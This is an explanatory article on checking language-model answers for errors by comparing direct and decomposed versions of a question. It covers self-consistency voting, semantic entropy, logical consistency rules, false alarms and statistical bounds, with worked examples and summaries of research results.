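# Disagreement between equivalent ways of breaking down a question as a sign that a model's answer is unreliable

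## The idea and the simpler checks it grew from

A disagreement check tests an AI model's answer by asking a question in two ways that must logically have the same correct answer, then flagging the answer if the results differ. At least one of two differing results must be wrong, so the check can expose a mistake even when the person running it doesn't know the correct answer. One common form compares a direct answer, given to the whole question at once, with a decomposed answer, made by asking the model smaller questions and combining its replies. The smaller questions are an equivalent decomposition if correct replies to all of them, combined as specified, must give the correct answer to the original question.

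Users have to decide whether to act on a model's reply without the answer key that comes with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions researchers use to measure models. The obvious check is to ask the model how sure it is. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, describe confidence stated this way as often too high. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models reply "I don't know" whenever their direct and decomposed answers disagreed. They also tried the simpler method of following each answer with "Are you sure?", which missed many errors because models often stood by wrong answers.

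A model's stated confidence still gives some information about whether its answer is right. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared sixteen ways of scoring a model's uncertainty, and stated confidence came second at sorting better answers from worse ones on questions with a single right answer. This is possible because a model that is overconfident on every question can still be a little less confident when it is wrong.

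### How a language model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a temperature of 0.5 turns them into about 0.94 and 0.06. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token.

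Models do better on many problems if they write out intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. For example, if a car park had three cars and two more arrived, a model asked for the total writes that there were three cars, that two more came, and that 3 + 2 = 5, then answers 5. The model chooses these steps itself, whereas in a decomposition someone fixes the steps beforehand and puts each one to the model as a question.

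A word problem in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) shows why the choice of steps matters. Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two randomly sampled reasoning chains reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

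### Self-consistency decoding

Wang, Wei and colleagues turned that observation into a procedure called self-consistency decoding. They gave the model a handful of worked examples with the reasoning written out, followed by the new question. They then sampled many chains of thought, 40 in the main experiments, at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7. They kept only the answer at the end of each chain and returned the most common one. The vote share is the fraction of sampled answers that match the returned answer.

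On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Weighting each chain's vote by the probability the model assigned to that chain did no better (74.1 percent), because those probabilities were nearly equal after adjusting for length.

Voting works when a model's wrong answers are spread out. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and each of six wrong answers 10 percent of the time. The right answer will almost always win a vote over many samples. But if the model gives the same wrong answer the other 60 percent of the time, the vote will almost always pick that one instead.

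The same paper also moved from voting to error detection. On GSM8K, the share of chains that agreed with the winning answer correlated highly with accuracy, and the paper proposed low agreement as a sign that the model has low confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports that engineers now use the vote share to decide which questions to pass to a more expensive model, how many samples to draw, and when a system should decline to answer.

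### Measuring how good a check is

Researchers test a check by running it on questions with known answers and counting how many right and wrong answers it flags. The invented table below lists ten answers with their vote shares. The check flags every answer with a share of 0.5 or less.

| Answer | Vote share | Correct? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.9 | no | no |
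| 4 | 0.8 | yes | no |
| 5 | 0.8 | yes | no |
| 6 | 0.7 | yes | no |
| 7 | 0.6 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 9 | 0.4 | no | yes |
| 10 | 0.3 | no | yes |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here two of three, or 0.67. Recall is the share of all wrong answers that the check flags, here two of four, or 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.57.

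Precision and F1 depend heavily on how often the model errs. The check in the table catches half of the wrong answers and wrongly flags one in six right answers. At those rates, its precision would be 25 percent for a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time and 96 percent for a model that is wrong 90 percent of the time. Error rates varied this widely between models on one of the benchmarks that Madhwal and colleagues used, from about 10 to about 90 percent. At a 90 percent error rate, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.95.

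AUROC is less sensitive to the error rate. It is the probability that a check scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The wrong answer has the lower vote share in 18 of them and ties in one, so the AUROC is 18.5 ÷ 24, or 0.77. Scoring answers at random would give 0.5, as would flagging everything. A check that outputs only "flag" or "no flag" produces many ties. With only its flags counted, the check in the table falls to 0.67.

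The Brier score treats confidence as a probability and takes the mean squared difference between that probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. The ten vote shares score 0.185. Answer 3, which was wrong with a vote share of 0.9, contributes 0.81 to the squared differences' total of 1.85, more than any other three answers together. Always stating 50 percent would score 0.25.

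### How the vote share has held up

Ding tested the vote share on 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition. Higher agreement went with more correct answers in every comparison, but weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

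The largest model, GPT-4.1, had the worst results. On the science questions it agreed with itself 89 percent of the time on average, but its majority answer was right only 48 percent of the time. Among the answers with at least 80 percent agreement, 48 percent were wrong. Its vote shares had a Brier score of 0.42, where lower is better. Predicting 50 percent for every question would score 0.25, and the best condition in the study reached only 0.26. However, vote shares were not designed to be calibrated probabilities, and with four options the majority's share cannot fall below 25 percent. The course runs also did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions and again found the larger model more consistent than the smaller one but no more accurate. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), which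 also studies the GPT-4.1 family, reports accuracy between 0.42 and 0.83 when agreement is high and calls such agreement graded evidence of correctness.

Part of the overstatement is statistical. The usual procedure picks the most common answer as the winner and measures its share on the same samples, so a lucky run both selects an answer and inflates its share. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, the winner's share over ten samples will average about 0.62, although its true probability is 0.50. Wang, Xiao and colleagues remove this upward bias by choosing the answer on one batch of samples and measuring its share on another. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral models, the corrected share had a lower calibration error than stated confidence in the large majority of comparisons. Ding's much smaller comparison, on 50 questions, found no clear winner between vote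 share and stated confidence. The correction also doesn't solve the more basic problem that a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers agree more often. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off while everything else stays the same. In all ten comparisons, turning it on raised the probability that two independently drawn wrong answers to the same question would match. On one mathematics benchmark, this probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller of two model sizes. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, which shrank the set of questions on which a vote could go either way by a factor of 2.7. The two effects roughly cancelled out in overall accuracy. Weighting the vote by other confidence signals did not beat a plain majority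 vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, after correction for multiple testing.

Voting now improves accuracy less on questions that models mostly get right. In a small study on easy material, *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) measured a gain of 1.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a mathematics benchmark, at about fifteen times the cost. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy on 1,037 law-school admission questions rose from 97.3 to 99.0 percent when it voted over five samples instead of using one. On hard questions, voting can lower expected accuracy, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found for small models on most of the science problems it tested. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples make that answer more likely to win the vote.

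### Semantic entropy

Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers or option letters. It is harder in free text, where the same answer can appear as different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues dealt with this by counting answers with the same meaning together.

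The method samples ten answers to one prompt at temperature 1. A second language model then groups the answers, placing two together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Such answers are semantically equivalent, meaning that they state the same facts even if their wording differs. Finally, the method computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out the answers are across them. If *p* is a group's share of the answers, the entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over the groups. This discrete version needs only the text of the answers. The full version also uses the probabilities that the first model assigned to them, and the two versions perform about equally well.

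One of the paper's examples asks what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but the model sometimes named G12D instead. If six of ten answers give G12C in various wordings, three give G12D and one gives another protein, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. For ten answers, entropy ranges from 0, when all have the same meaning, to 2.30, when all have different meanings. Unlike the vote share, entropy also depends on how scattered the remaining answers are. A split of six to four has the same top share, 0.6, but an entropy of only 0.67, because the other four answers agree.

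Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning reached 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.698. The method was designed to detect "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that it would not catch mistakes that a model makes consistently.

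Later work has mostly confirmed that semantic entropy is useful, but with lower scores. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) retested several error detectors after finding that the common practice of marking answers by word overlap with a reference answer agreed poorly with human judgement. When a language model marked the answers instead, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.760 on a Llama model and 0.712 on a Mistral model, and it held up better than the other detectors. But simple statistics of answer length did about as well or better, so it is harder to say how much of semantic entropy's success comes from tracking meaning.

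Ten samples are also rather few. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) showed in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the discrete version is too low on average, because the sample misses some meanings the model could produce. They corrected for this with a method from ecology, which estimates the number of unseen species from the number seen exactly once. In the sotorasib example, one of the ten answers has a meaning that no other answer shares, so the sample covers an estimated 90 percent of the possible meanings. Three meanings were observed, so the estimated total is 3.3. Estimates of the total number of meanings, with some refinements, flagged wrong answers as well as or better than many more elaborate scores.

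Variation between answers is also a less reliable sign of error when a question has more than one right answer. A model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War can answer "Royalists" once and "Parliamentarians" the next time, and be right both times. *Why Don't You Know?* built 539 sets of matched questions to measure this effect. On a scale where 0 means sorting answers at random and 1 means sorting them perfectly, semantic entropy scored 0.59 when each question had one right answer and 0.43 when it had several. The score for the model's stated confidence fell further, from 0.61 to 0.26.

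### Resampling, rewording and re-decomposing

Self-consistency decoding and semantic entropy both sample repeatedly from the same prompt, so they show how widely the model's probability is spread over different answers to that prompt. They miss errors that recur in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines such errors in detail.

Rewording changes how a question is presented but keeps its meaning. Henry's problem, for example, could begin with the 15 miles at the end of the ride instead of the 20 at the start. If the answer changes, it depended on something that should not matter. Ding ran this kind of test by shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions, and Althoubi reports that the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29. Some of the earlier agreement had depended on an option's place in the list, and anyone who only resampled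 would have mistaken it for confidence. Farquhar and colleagues suggested rephrasing as an extension of their method and compared it to cross-examination.

When a question is only reworded, the model still chooses how to solve it and may use the same faulty method every time. Breaking the question into different sub-questions changes the method. For Henry's ride, one way is to ask where the second stop was and then how far that is from mile 20. Another is to ask how many miles lie outside the stretch between the stops and subtract them from 60, which doesn't require locating the second stop. Both must give 25. If a model answers 40 to the whole question but 25 through either set of sub-questions, its answer depends on the method, and forty samples of the original prompt might never have shown this.

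Madhwal and colleagues split the question of which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital into three: which countries were the founders, what their capitals are, and which of those capitals is furthest north. A model answering directly might rely on a loose association between words in the question, whereas the sub-questions require it to produce each fact separately. If the model gets a fact wrong that every breakdown needs, such as the list of founders, its answers can all carry the same error and still agree.

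At any temperature above zero, a direct and a decomposed answer can differ because of random sampling alone, so a check that compares one sample of each partly measures randomness. Madhwal and colleagues therefore used greedy decoding for eight of their nine models; users could not set the temperature of the ninth, GPT-5.1. Re-decomposing also takes more work than resampling or paraphrasing, because whoever builds the check has to argue that the sub-questions together are equivalent to the original question. Resampling reuses the same prompt, and a competent reader can usually tell whether a paraphrase has kept the meaning.

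## When two ways of asking are logically equivalent

The claim that two ways of asking must have the same answer is a special case of a rule that Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr set out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). Suppose that some questions *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ stand in a relation *P*, and that whenever *P* holds, their true answers must stand in a relation *Q*. A model *f* is consistent if its own answers follow the same rule:

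*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ))

If *P* holds and the model's answers violate *Q*, at least one answer is wrong, because the true answers satisfy *Q*. The rule doesn't show which one. To use it, a person only has to be able to check *P* and *Q*. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing and use it to check relations between several runs of a program.

For a paraphrase, *P* means that two questions ask the same thing, and *Q* means that their answers match. *Q* can also require the answers to follow an order. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5 percent, the model first refused bail and then granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. We can tell that something is wrong without deciding who deserves bail. They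 also applied the rule to chess positions and forecasts.

For an equivalent decomposition, *P* means that the sub-questions together settle the original question, and *Q* means that the direct answer equals the answer obtained by combining the sub-answers. In the example of Henry's ride, the distance between the stops must equal the second stop's position minus 20.

Many decompositions are chains, in which a later sub-question contains the model's answer to an earlier one. If the first answer is wrong, the model can answer the second question correctly and still reach a wrong result, because that question is about the wrong thing. If every answer in the chain were right, the last one would match the right answer to the whole question. A mismatch between the last answer and the direct answer therefore proves an error, either in the direct answer or somewhere in the chain.

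Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules that hold without exception, so that every violation is a real error. They accepted that they would find fewer errors this way than with looser rules. But GPT-4 wrote some of their paraphrases, and they concede that a few may describe a slightly different event despite manual checks.

### Compositional and hypothetical consistency

Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, defined two narrower kinds of consistency. One of them, compositional consistency, means that a model's answer stays the same when part of the question is replaced with the model's own answer to that part. For example, the experimenter asks the model for 2×3, which is part of (2×3)+(6/2). If the model answers 6, the experimenter then asks for 6+(6/2), and the model should give the same result as it gives for the original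 expression.

Their definition also requires the answer to the sub-expression to be correct, so it classifies some cases differently from a plain disagreement check, which compares only the two final answers. The invented answers below show the four possibilities.

| Answer to 2×3 | Answer after substitution | Direct answer | Chen and colleagues' label | Disagreement check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
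| 6 | 9 | 9 | consistent | no flag |
| 6 | 9 | 12 | inconsistent | flag |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | inconsistent | no flag |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | neither | flag |

In the third row, the model says that 2×3 is 5 and that 5+(6/2) is 9, two mistakes that cancel out. In the fourth, it again says that 2×3 is 5 but computes 5+(6/2) correctly, so it gets 8 instead of 9. A disagreement check flags the direct answer there even though it is right. Chen and colleagues' way of labelling the rows requires knowing what 2×3 is, so their definition suits research on questions with known answers better than everyday use.

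The researchers generated 400 arithmetic expressions with up to five levels of nesting and whole numbers from 1 to 999. Parentheses fixed the order of operations, so each substitution was valid. The prompts contained three to ten worked examples. Between August 2022 and June 2023, the researchers tested several GPT-3 models and GPT-4. GPT-4 did best, clearly ahead of text-davinci-003 in second place, but both were compositionally consistent less than half the time. In 90 percent of the inconsistent cases, the model evaluated the sub-expression correctly but gave two different final answers.

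A second task asked the models to translate questions about US geography into a formal query language. A model passed if it translated a phrase correctly and the same translation appeared inside its translation of the whole question. The best models passed less than 65 percent of the time. Their true consistency may have been lower, because this test is looser than the definition of consistency.

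Hypothetical consistency concerns a model's predictions of its own output. If a model names a certain film when asked for the best film of 2022, it should name the same one when asked how it would answer that question. The correct answer to the second question is whatever the model answers to the first, so a mismatch under greedy decoding shows that the model mispredicted its own output. It doesn't show that the original output was wrong.

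Chen and colleagues tested this by giving a model the start of a passage and five possible continuations, including one of its own, three from other models and one from the original text. Random guessing would pick the model's own continuation 20 percent of the time, and the smaller GPT-3 models did about that well. Text-davinci-003 picked its own 26 to 31 percent of the time for Wikipedia passages and 30 to 37 percent for everyday conversations. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 reached about 60 percent on the conversations when the continuations were six words long.

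### Newer models

More capable models more often give the same answer whether a question is asked directly or broken into sub-questions. Madhwal and colleagues measured this on questions that require a chain of several facts, showing the model all the sub-questions in one prompt. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024, gave equivalent answers to between 14 and 41 percent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. For GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, the range was 65 to 94 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the arithmetic results, because here two identical wrong answers count as agreement.

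In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied whether models that can solve the parts of a mathematics problem can also solve the whole. GPT-5.4 Thinking broke each problem into intermediate steps. The researchers then tested six models, including gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V3.1, on each step alone and on the full problem, with eight attempts at each. They also gave the models the full problem with a list of the steps, and again with the steps and their correct answers.

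Each model solved every step at least once but never solved the full problem, even when given the correct intermediate answers, on 33 to 48 percent of the 354 problems. The range fell to 24 to 37 percent after the researchers removed problems with suspected grading or formatting errors. On one problem, a version of Qwen3-8B solved both steps in all eight attempts but failed all eight attempts at the full problem when given both answers. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved the full problem in six of eight attempts.

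These percentages don't estimate how often models fail this way on ordinary problems, because the researchers selected problems that one of the six models failed as a whole but could solve step by step. They also withheld the final step, which combines the others, because its answer is essentially the answer to the problem. The remaining steps were not equivalent to the whole problem, so a model could get all of them right and the problem wrong without contradicting itself. The study shows that models still have trouble combining correct parts, which is one reason direct and decomposed answers differ.

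None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### A question with three defensible answers

Everything so far assumes that *P* holds, which is harder to guarantee in ordinary language than in arithmetic. For example, Madhwal and colleagues ask which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. This question has at least three answers, though it appears to have only one.

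Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded the European Economic Community by signing the Treaty of Rome in 1957. The European Union dates from the Maastricht Treaty, which took effect in 1993. Twelve states signed that treaty in 1992, including Denmark, which was not a founder of the Community. West Germany's capital in 1957 was Bonn, and Berlin became the capital of the reunified country in 1990.

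| Founders | Germany's capital | Northernmost capital | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six states of 1957 | Berlin | Berlin, 52.5° N | Germany |
| Six states of 1957 | Bonn | Amsterdam, 52.4° N | Netherlands |
| Twelve states of 1992 | Berlin or Bonn | Copenhagen, 55.7° N | Denmark |

A model might take "founding member" to mean the original six when it answers directly, and reply "Germany". When asked separately which countries founded the European Union, it might list the twelve Maastricht signatories and arrive at Denmark. A disagreement check would flag the answer, even though the wording allowed both readings and the model answered each correctly. The model may know every relevant fact, including both treaties and the location of every capital.

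The flag is still useful because it shows that the question needs clarifying. But replying "I don't know" would misdescribe the problem. A better response is to choose one meaning, for example "Of the six states that signed the Treaty of Rome, which has the northernmost capital today?", and run both versions again. If the disagreement disappears, the ambiguity caused it. Otherwise, the model has probably made a mistake.

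Madhwal and colleagues tried to remove such questions before testing, dropping 55 of 1,488 because the answer changed over time, the wording was unclear or the decomposition was faulty. Some ambiguity seems to have remained. One remaining question was about the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered directly with the Wilshire Grand Center in Los Angeles, which the benchmark counts as correct. When it worked through sub-questions, it answered with Salesforce Tower in San Francisco. The researchers attribute the second answer to outdated information. However, the Wilshire Grand is taller only if its spire counts, so the model may have used another definition of height.

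### Other sources of false alarms

A check can also flag a correct direct answer when the question is clear. One cause is a plan whose sub-questions don't fully answer the original question. The published plan for the European Union question has a small fault of this kind. Its last sub-question is which city is northernmost, but the answer to the original question should be a country. A literal comparison of "Germany" with "Berlin" would therefore produce a false disagreement. The plan needs a final step that identifies the city's country.

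A poor plan can make a model miss an answer it would otherwise have found. When Wang, Ma and colleagues gave one model steps taken from a different problem, it solved 78 of the 354 problems, compared with 96 with no steps and 123 with the right ones. The most direct remedy is for a person to check each plan before using it, as Madhwal and colleagues did in their main experiments. Another is to get a second plan from an independent source and see whether the result changes. Wang, Ma and colleagues did this with a second AI model, and the outcome was the same for 83 to 87 percent of problems.

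Even a sensible plan can lose context between steps. *Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.3 70B. The model was asked what mythology the birthplace of Eutychides, an ancient Greek sculptor, belongs to. Its direct answer, "Greek mythology", was correct. When the question was broken down, the first sub-question asked where Eutychides was born, and the model correctly answered "Sicyon". The second asked what Sicyon is a part of but didn't mention mythology, so the model answered with the region around the city, "Corinthia".

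Each sub-question should therefore make sense on its own, as "Which mythology does Sicyon belong to?" would. The experimenter could instead show the model the original question at every step, but then it might repeat its direct answer instead of working through the parts, and the two answers would no longer be separate evidence. Losing context may make even strong models less accurate. On MuSiQue, one of the benchmarks Madhwal and colleagues used, GPT-5.1 was right 54 percent of the time, whether it answered directly or saw all the sub-questions together. When it received them one at a time, its accuracy fell to 46 percent. Mistakes carried over from one step to the next could also explain part of this drop.

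A person or program then has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, and that judgment can be wrong. Bottman and colleagues compared twelve models on DROP, a reading benchmark on which most answers are numbers, to see whether models that gave more consistent answers were also more accurate. When the scoring program compared numbers by value, the correlation was 0.86. Under the benchmark's usual scoring, which treats "five" and "5" as different, it fell to 0.37 and was no longer statistically significant. The models' answers were identical in both cases, but the scoring rule affected both measured consistency and measured accuracy. With a language model as the judge, the correlation was 0.72.

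A lenient judge makes the opposite mistake and misses real disagreements. Madhwal and colleagues told their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to accept numbers within 5 percent of each other, except for dates. That is reasonable for a country's area, but it makes 20 and 21 equivalent even when the question asks for an exact count. The judge could also accept a list that was a subset of another, unless the question asked for a specific number of items, so a list of the six founders could pass as equivalent to a list of the twelve. The remedy is to choose the matching rule by the type of answer and to have a person review a sample of the judge's decisions, including some where it found agreement.

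The last source of false alarms is sampling noise. Suppose a model gives one answer 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent of the time, however the question is asked. Two independent answers will differ 32 percent of the time. If the question has only one right answer, such a disagreement still proves that at least one of the two is wrong, but asking the same way twice could also have revealed the error.

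Repeating the same wording shows how much of the inconsistency comes from randomness. Fluri and colleagues asked a model the same forecasting question four times and compared the results with those for four different wordings. Randomness accounted for less than 20 percent of the large inconsistencies, those with gaps of more than 0.2 between the stated probabilities. They needed this control even at temperature zero because OpenAI's models still varied somewhat from run to run.

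For a decomposition, it is best to repeat both versions, because answering in several steps can add more randomness than answering in one. Let *p* be the probability of each possible final answer when the model answers directly, and *q* its probability when the model goes through the sub-questions. Two direct answers differ with probability 1 − Σ*p*², and two decomposed answers differ with probability 1 − Σ*q*². A direct answer differs from a decomposed one with probability 1 − Σ*pq*, which equals the average of the first two probabilities plus ½Σ(*p* − *q*)². This extra term is zero only if both ways of asking give the same probabilities for the final answers.

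For example, suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The model answers A 80 percent of the time when asked the direct version and 30 percent of the time when asked the decomposed version. Two answers to the direct version will disagree 32 percent of the time, and two answers to the decomposed version will disagree 42 percent of the time, for an average of 37 percent. An answer to the direct version will disagree with an answer to the decomposed version 62 percent of the time. The additional 25 percentage points come from changing how the question is asked.

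### Plans written by a model

Checking every plan by hand is practical for a benchmark but not for a system that answers thousands of new questions a day, which would need a model to write the plans. Madhwal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, write decompositions for their benchmarks and then inspected 120 of them, 20 from each of six benchmarks. They judged 103, or 86 percent, to be valid. Given the small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 91 percent. A plan passed if it stayed consistent with the original question and kept its chain of reasoning, which is somewhat looser than strict equivalence.

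Stricter requirements leave fewer usable plans. In the mathematics study by Wang, Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Thinking produced valid sets of steps for only 1,024 of 2,000 problems. The steps also had to be gradable by a program and could not give away the final answer, so the low figure doesn't mean that half the plans were illogical.

A check could still be useful if one plan in seven were faulty, but the faulty plans would reduce its precision most when the model is usually right. Suppose that with valid plans, a check flags 80 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones, giving it an AUROC of 0.85. Suppose also that a faulty plan causes a flag half the time, whether or not the direct answer is right. With one faulty plan in seven, the check would flag 76 percent of wrong answers and 16 percent of right ones, and its AUROC would fall only to 0.80. But for a model that is wrong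 10 percent of the time, precision would drop from 47 to 35 percent, because most of the extra flags would be on right answers.

An experiment in *Consistency and Uncertainty* (Khan and Fu, 2024) supports the view that imperfect equivalents can still be useful. Khan and Fu took a model's answer to a question about a picture and gave both the answer and the picture to a smaller model, which wrote new questions that should have the same answer. They then put up to five of these to the first model and counted how often its answer stayed the same. Many of the new questions were not real rephrasings. For a picture of people eating a big sandwich, the original question was what type of food they were eating, and one supposed rephrasing was "Why are the people hungry?"

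Answers that stayed the same across more of these questions were still more often right. Khan and Fu measured what share of questions a model called BLIP could answer while keeping its error rate at 20 percent, starting with the answers it was most confident in. On a benchmark that requires outside knowledge, it could answer 25 percent of all questions. Among the questions on which all five new versions produced the same answer, it could answer 44 percent. But those questions made up only about 40 percent of the benchmark, so 44 percent of them is about 18 percent of the total. The result therefore doesn't show that filtering for stable answers let the model answer more questions at the same error rate.

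The method helped much less on questions that people had written specifically to fool such models. With an allowed error rate of 40 percent, BLIP could answer 51 percent of all these questions and 53 percent of those with full agreement. With an allowed error rate of 30 percent, it could answer 9 percent of all the questions and 4 percent of those with full agreement.

Khan and Fu explain their positive results by arguing that the two questions being compared only need to have the same true answer, not the same meaning, and that any question has many others that share its answer. A model that has understood the picture should answer them all alike, whereas a model that understands it poorly is more likely to change its answer as the wording changes. This replaces the relation "means the same" in Fluri and colleagues' rule with the weaker relation "has the same answer". When that weaker relation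 holds, conflicting answers still prove that the model has made an error.

The generated questions were not always equivalent to the original. For the question "What is this object, please?", which had the answer "scissors", one generated question was "What are the scissors being used for?" A correct answer to that question would differ from "scissors", and the check would treat the difference as a sign that the model's answer was unreliable.

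## What disagreement proves and how far agreement can be trusted

Suppose a question has exactly one right answer and its decomposition is valid, so that any disagreement comes from the model. The direct and decomposed answers then have four possible outcomes: both are right, exactly one is right, both give the same wrong answer, or they give different wrong answers. A disagreement check flags only the second and fourth cases. How much we can infer from a flag, or from the absence of one, depends on how common each outcome is.

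### A lower bound on error

Let *d* be the share of questions on which the two answers differ, *e*₁ the error rate of the direct answers and *e*₂ the error rate of the decomposed answers. Every disagreement contains at least one error, so

*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ *d*

and the average of the two error rates is at least *d*/2. For Mistral 7B, whose lowest agreement in the study by Madhwal and colleagues was 14 percent, this guarantees an average error rate of at least 43 percent on that benchmark. For GPT-5.1, whose lowest was 65 percent, it guarantees at least 17.5 percent.

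These figures assume that the judge compared the answers correctly and that every question and plan was sound. If a share *m* of the questions has a faulty plan or several right answers, disagreements on up to that share of questions may occur without any model error, and the guaranteed minimum for the average error rate falls to (*d* − *m*)/2. If one plan in seven is faulty, for example, a disagreement rate of 35 percent guarantees only that the average error rate is at least about 10 percent. A related bound applies when the answers are probabilities.

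The bound doesn't show which method made the errors. If they are all in the decomposed answers, every flag on a direct answer is a false alarm. If the two methods are equally accurate, however, the direct answer is wrong in half of the disagreements where exactly one method is right and in all of the disagreements where neither is, so the check's precision is at least 50 percent.

The same argument applies to more than two versions of a question. Only one answer can be right, so the average error rate is at least one minus the average share of versions that give the most common answer. If three ways of working out Henry's ride give 40, 25 and 25, at least one is wrong, and if they give 40, 25 and 20, at least two are wrong.

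Agreement gives no matching upper limit on error. A program that answers "42" to every question never contradicts itself and is nearly always wrong. Counting the errors exactly shows where the limit fails:

*e*₁ + *e*₂ = *d* + *w* + 2*s*

Here *w* is the share of questions on which the two answers are wrong in different ways, and *s* is the share on which they are wrong in the same way. Each shared error adds two errors to the total and nothing to the disagreement rate, so the actual error rate can be much higher than the minimum that disagreement proves. On Ding's science questions, GPT-4.1's average agreement of 89 percent proved only that at least 11 percent of its individual answers were wrong, but its majority answers were wrong 52 percent of the time.

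The error rates of the two methods can't differ by more than *d*, the share of questions on which their answers disagree. Suppose a researcher has checked the decomposed answers against a key and found 95 percent of them right. If the direct answers match them on 90 percent of the questions, at least 85 percent of the direct answers must be right. This reasoning works only if the accuracy of one method is already known.

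### How much agreement raises the probability of being right

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what agreement is worth on average. In terms of odds, it is

P(right | agree) / P(wrong | agree) = P(right) / P(wrong) × P(agree | right) / P(agree | wrong)

The last fraction compares how often the decomposed answer matches a right direct answer with how often it matches a wrong one. Agreement is strong evidence that the direct answer is right only if the decomposed answer rarely matches a wrong one.

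Suppose that the direct and decomposed answers are each right 70 percent of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. When the direct answer is right, the decomposed answer matches it 70 percent of the time. When the direct answer is wrong, the decomposed answer matches it 3 percent of the time, because it must also be wrong (30 percent) and be the same one of the ten wrong answers (10 percent). Agreement therefore multiplies the original odds of 7 to 3 by about 23, so an agreed answer is right 98 percent of the time.

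Now suppose both methods are still right 70 percent of the time but often make the same mistake. Both are right on 65 percent of the questions, and exactly one is right on 10 percent. They give the same wrong answer on 20 percent and different wrong answers on 5 percent.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | 65% |
| Exactly one right | 42% | 10% |
| Same wrong answer | 0.9% | 20% |
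| Different wrong answers | 8.1% | 5% |
| Direct answers flagged | 50.1% | 15% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 98% | 76% |
| Recall | 97% | 33% |
| Precision | 58% | 67% |
| AUROC of the flags | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Average error rate guaranteed by the bound | 25% | 7.5% |

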